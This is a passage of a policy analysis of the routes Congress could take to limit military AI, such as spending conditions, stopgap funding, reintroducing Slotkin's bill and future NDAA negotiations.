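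An even weaker version would leave the law unchanged. Negotiators could move a disputed AI limit into the explanatory statement that accompanies the final act, where it would be only a request. The reports that committees publish with their bills contain similar nonbinding instructions, called "directive report language", for the department to brief members or study a subject. Officials usually follow these instructions to stay on good terms with the people who write their budget.

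A reporting duty faces few political obstacles but, like a ban, it has to be part of a bill that passes. If the NDAA fails, the duty fails too, unless Congress puts it into a spending bill.

### A condition on defense spending

The NDAA authorizes programs, but a separate appropriations act provides the money. Congress could add a sentence to that act barring the department from using any of the funds for a particular purpose, such as letting AI launch a nuclear weapon.

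Unlike Slotkin's bill, S. 4113, such a condition would carry penalties. Officials who spend money on something Congress has forbidden can violate the Antideficiency Act, which allows for dismissal and, for willful violations, prosecution. The condition could also reach beyond the Defense Department, because the defense spending bill funds the wider intelligence community, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. With the right wording, a surveillance limit could bind the CIA, which S. 4113 would not cover.

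Funding conditions work best for simple prohibitions, such as "No funds for AI that carries out a nuclear launch." Slotkin's waiver, with its error test and notices, and the Senate's two-stage weapon reviews would be harder to include because both chambers have rules against writing detailed policy into spending bills. A condition also normally expires with the funding, so Congress would have to renew it every year.

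Officials may also look for other money to get around a spending restriction. In the 1980s Congress used spending laws to restrict support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and members of the Reagan administration secretly funded the rebels with profits from arms sales to Iran. This would be harder to do with an AI program that needs the department's computers and staff, but a surveillance tool that one agency buys and another uses could raise a similar problem.

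The immediate obstacle was that Congress had not agreed on a defense spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated 15 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began, and was still a working text for the committee's markup. The committee recommended about $1.07 trillion in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Beinart reported that Coons expected the final figure to be closer to $1 trillion.

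Part of the disagreement comes from the failure of reconciliation, the one-time measure through which the administration had wanted to provide some of the money. Senate Republican appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of that money into the annual bill. Coons, the senior Democrat on the defense spending subcommittee, is well placed to propose an AI condition while the two sides negotiate the funding.

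If they do not agree by 11 December, Congress will probably pass another stopgap. A stopgap usually continues the previous year's funding on the same terms, so a new AI condition would need a special exception. Fiscal 2025 was the first full year the military spent under stopgap funding, according to the Senate committee's statement. But a shorter stopgap, ending in early 2027, could help supporters of AI limits, because the new Democratic majorities would then write the full-year bill.

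Henrietta Treyz of the policy research firm Veda Partners expected some Democrats to support a stopgap in December because they wanted to start the new Congress without a shutdown, Marketplace reported. A stopgap would postpone the argument over conditions on the money until Democrats chair the committees.

### Starting again in January

If the NDAA passes without strong AI limits, or does not pass, Slotkin can reintroduce her bill in the new Congress. She could revise it first, using the other 2026 texts to close gaps such as the one in her nuclear ban.

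Slotkin would still have to settle differences with her own party, especially with Gillibrand over who can approve exceptions. As chair, Reed could start from his own text instead of S. 4113. Her call for a pause on advanced AI would also compete with the narrower military bill for members' attention.

The House would be the easier chamber because Democrats will control the Rules Committee and a simple majority can pass a bill on military AI. In the Senate, even a Democratic majority would need 60 votes for cloture, so supporters would still need Republicans unless Democrats won 60 seats or changed the rules. Walker points out that Trump could still veto a bill.

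Those obstacles make the next NDAA the likely vehicle again. Congressional Research Service lists show that presidents vetoed defense authorization bills for six fiscal years between 1979 and 2021, but Congress still enacted one for each of those years. A veto can end a stand-alone AI bill, but vetoing the NDAA leads to another round of bargaining or an override vote.

The drawback is that, if the fiscal 2028 bill follows the timetable of the last two, the committees will write their drafts in the spring and early summer of 2027 and the final act won't arrive until around December. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin initial operations on 1 October, so the Pentagon could be organizing its autonomous forces for two months or more before a new statutory limit took effect.

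Democratic chairs could use their other powers sooner. From January they could call Hegseth and Emil Michael to testify about the rewritten directive, demand overdue reports and ask how often the department had waived its reviews. Hearings would not bind the Pentagon, but they could show whether its actions matched the assurances it gave in 2026, and supply evidence for a limit in the next defense bill.
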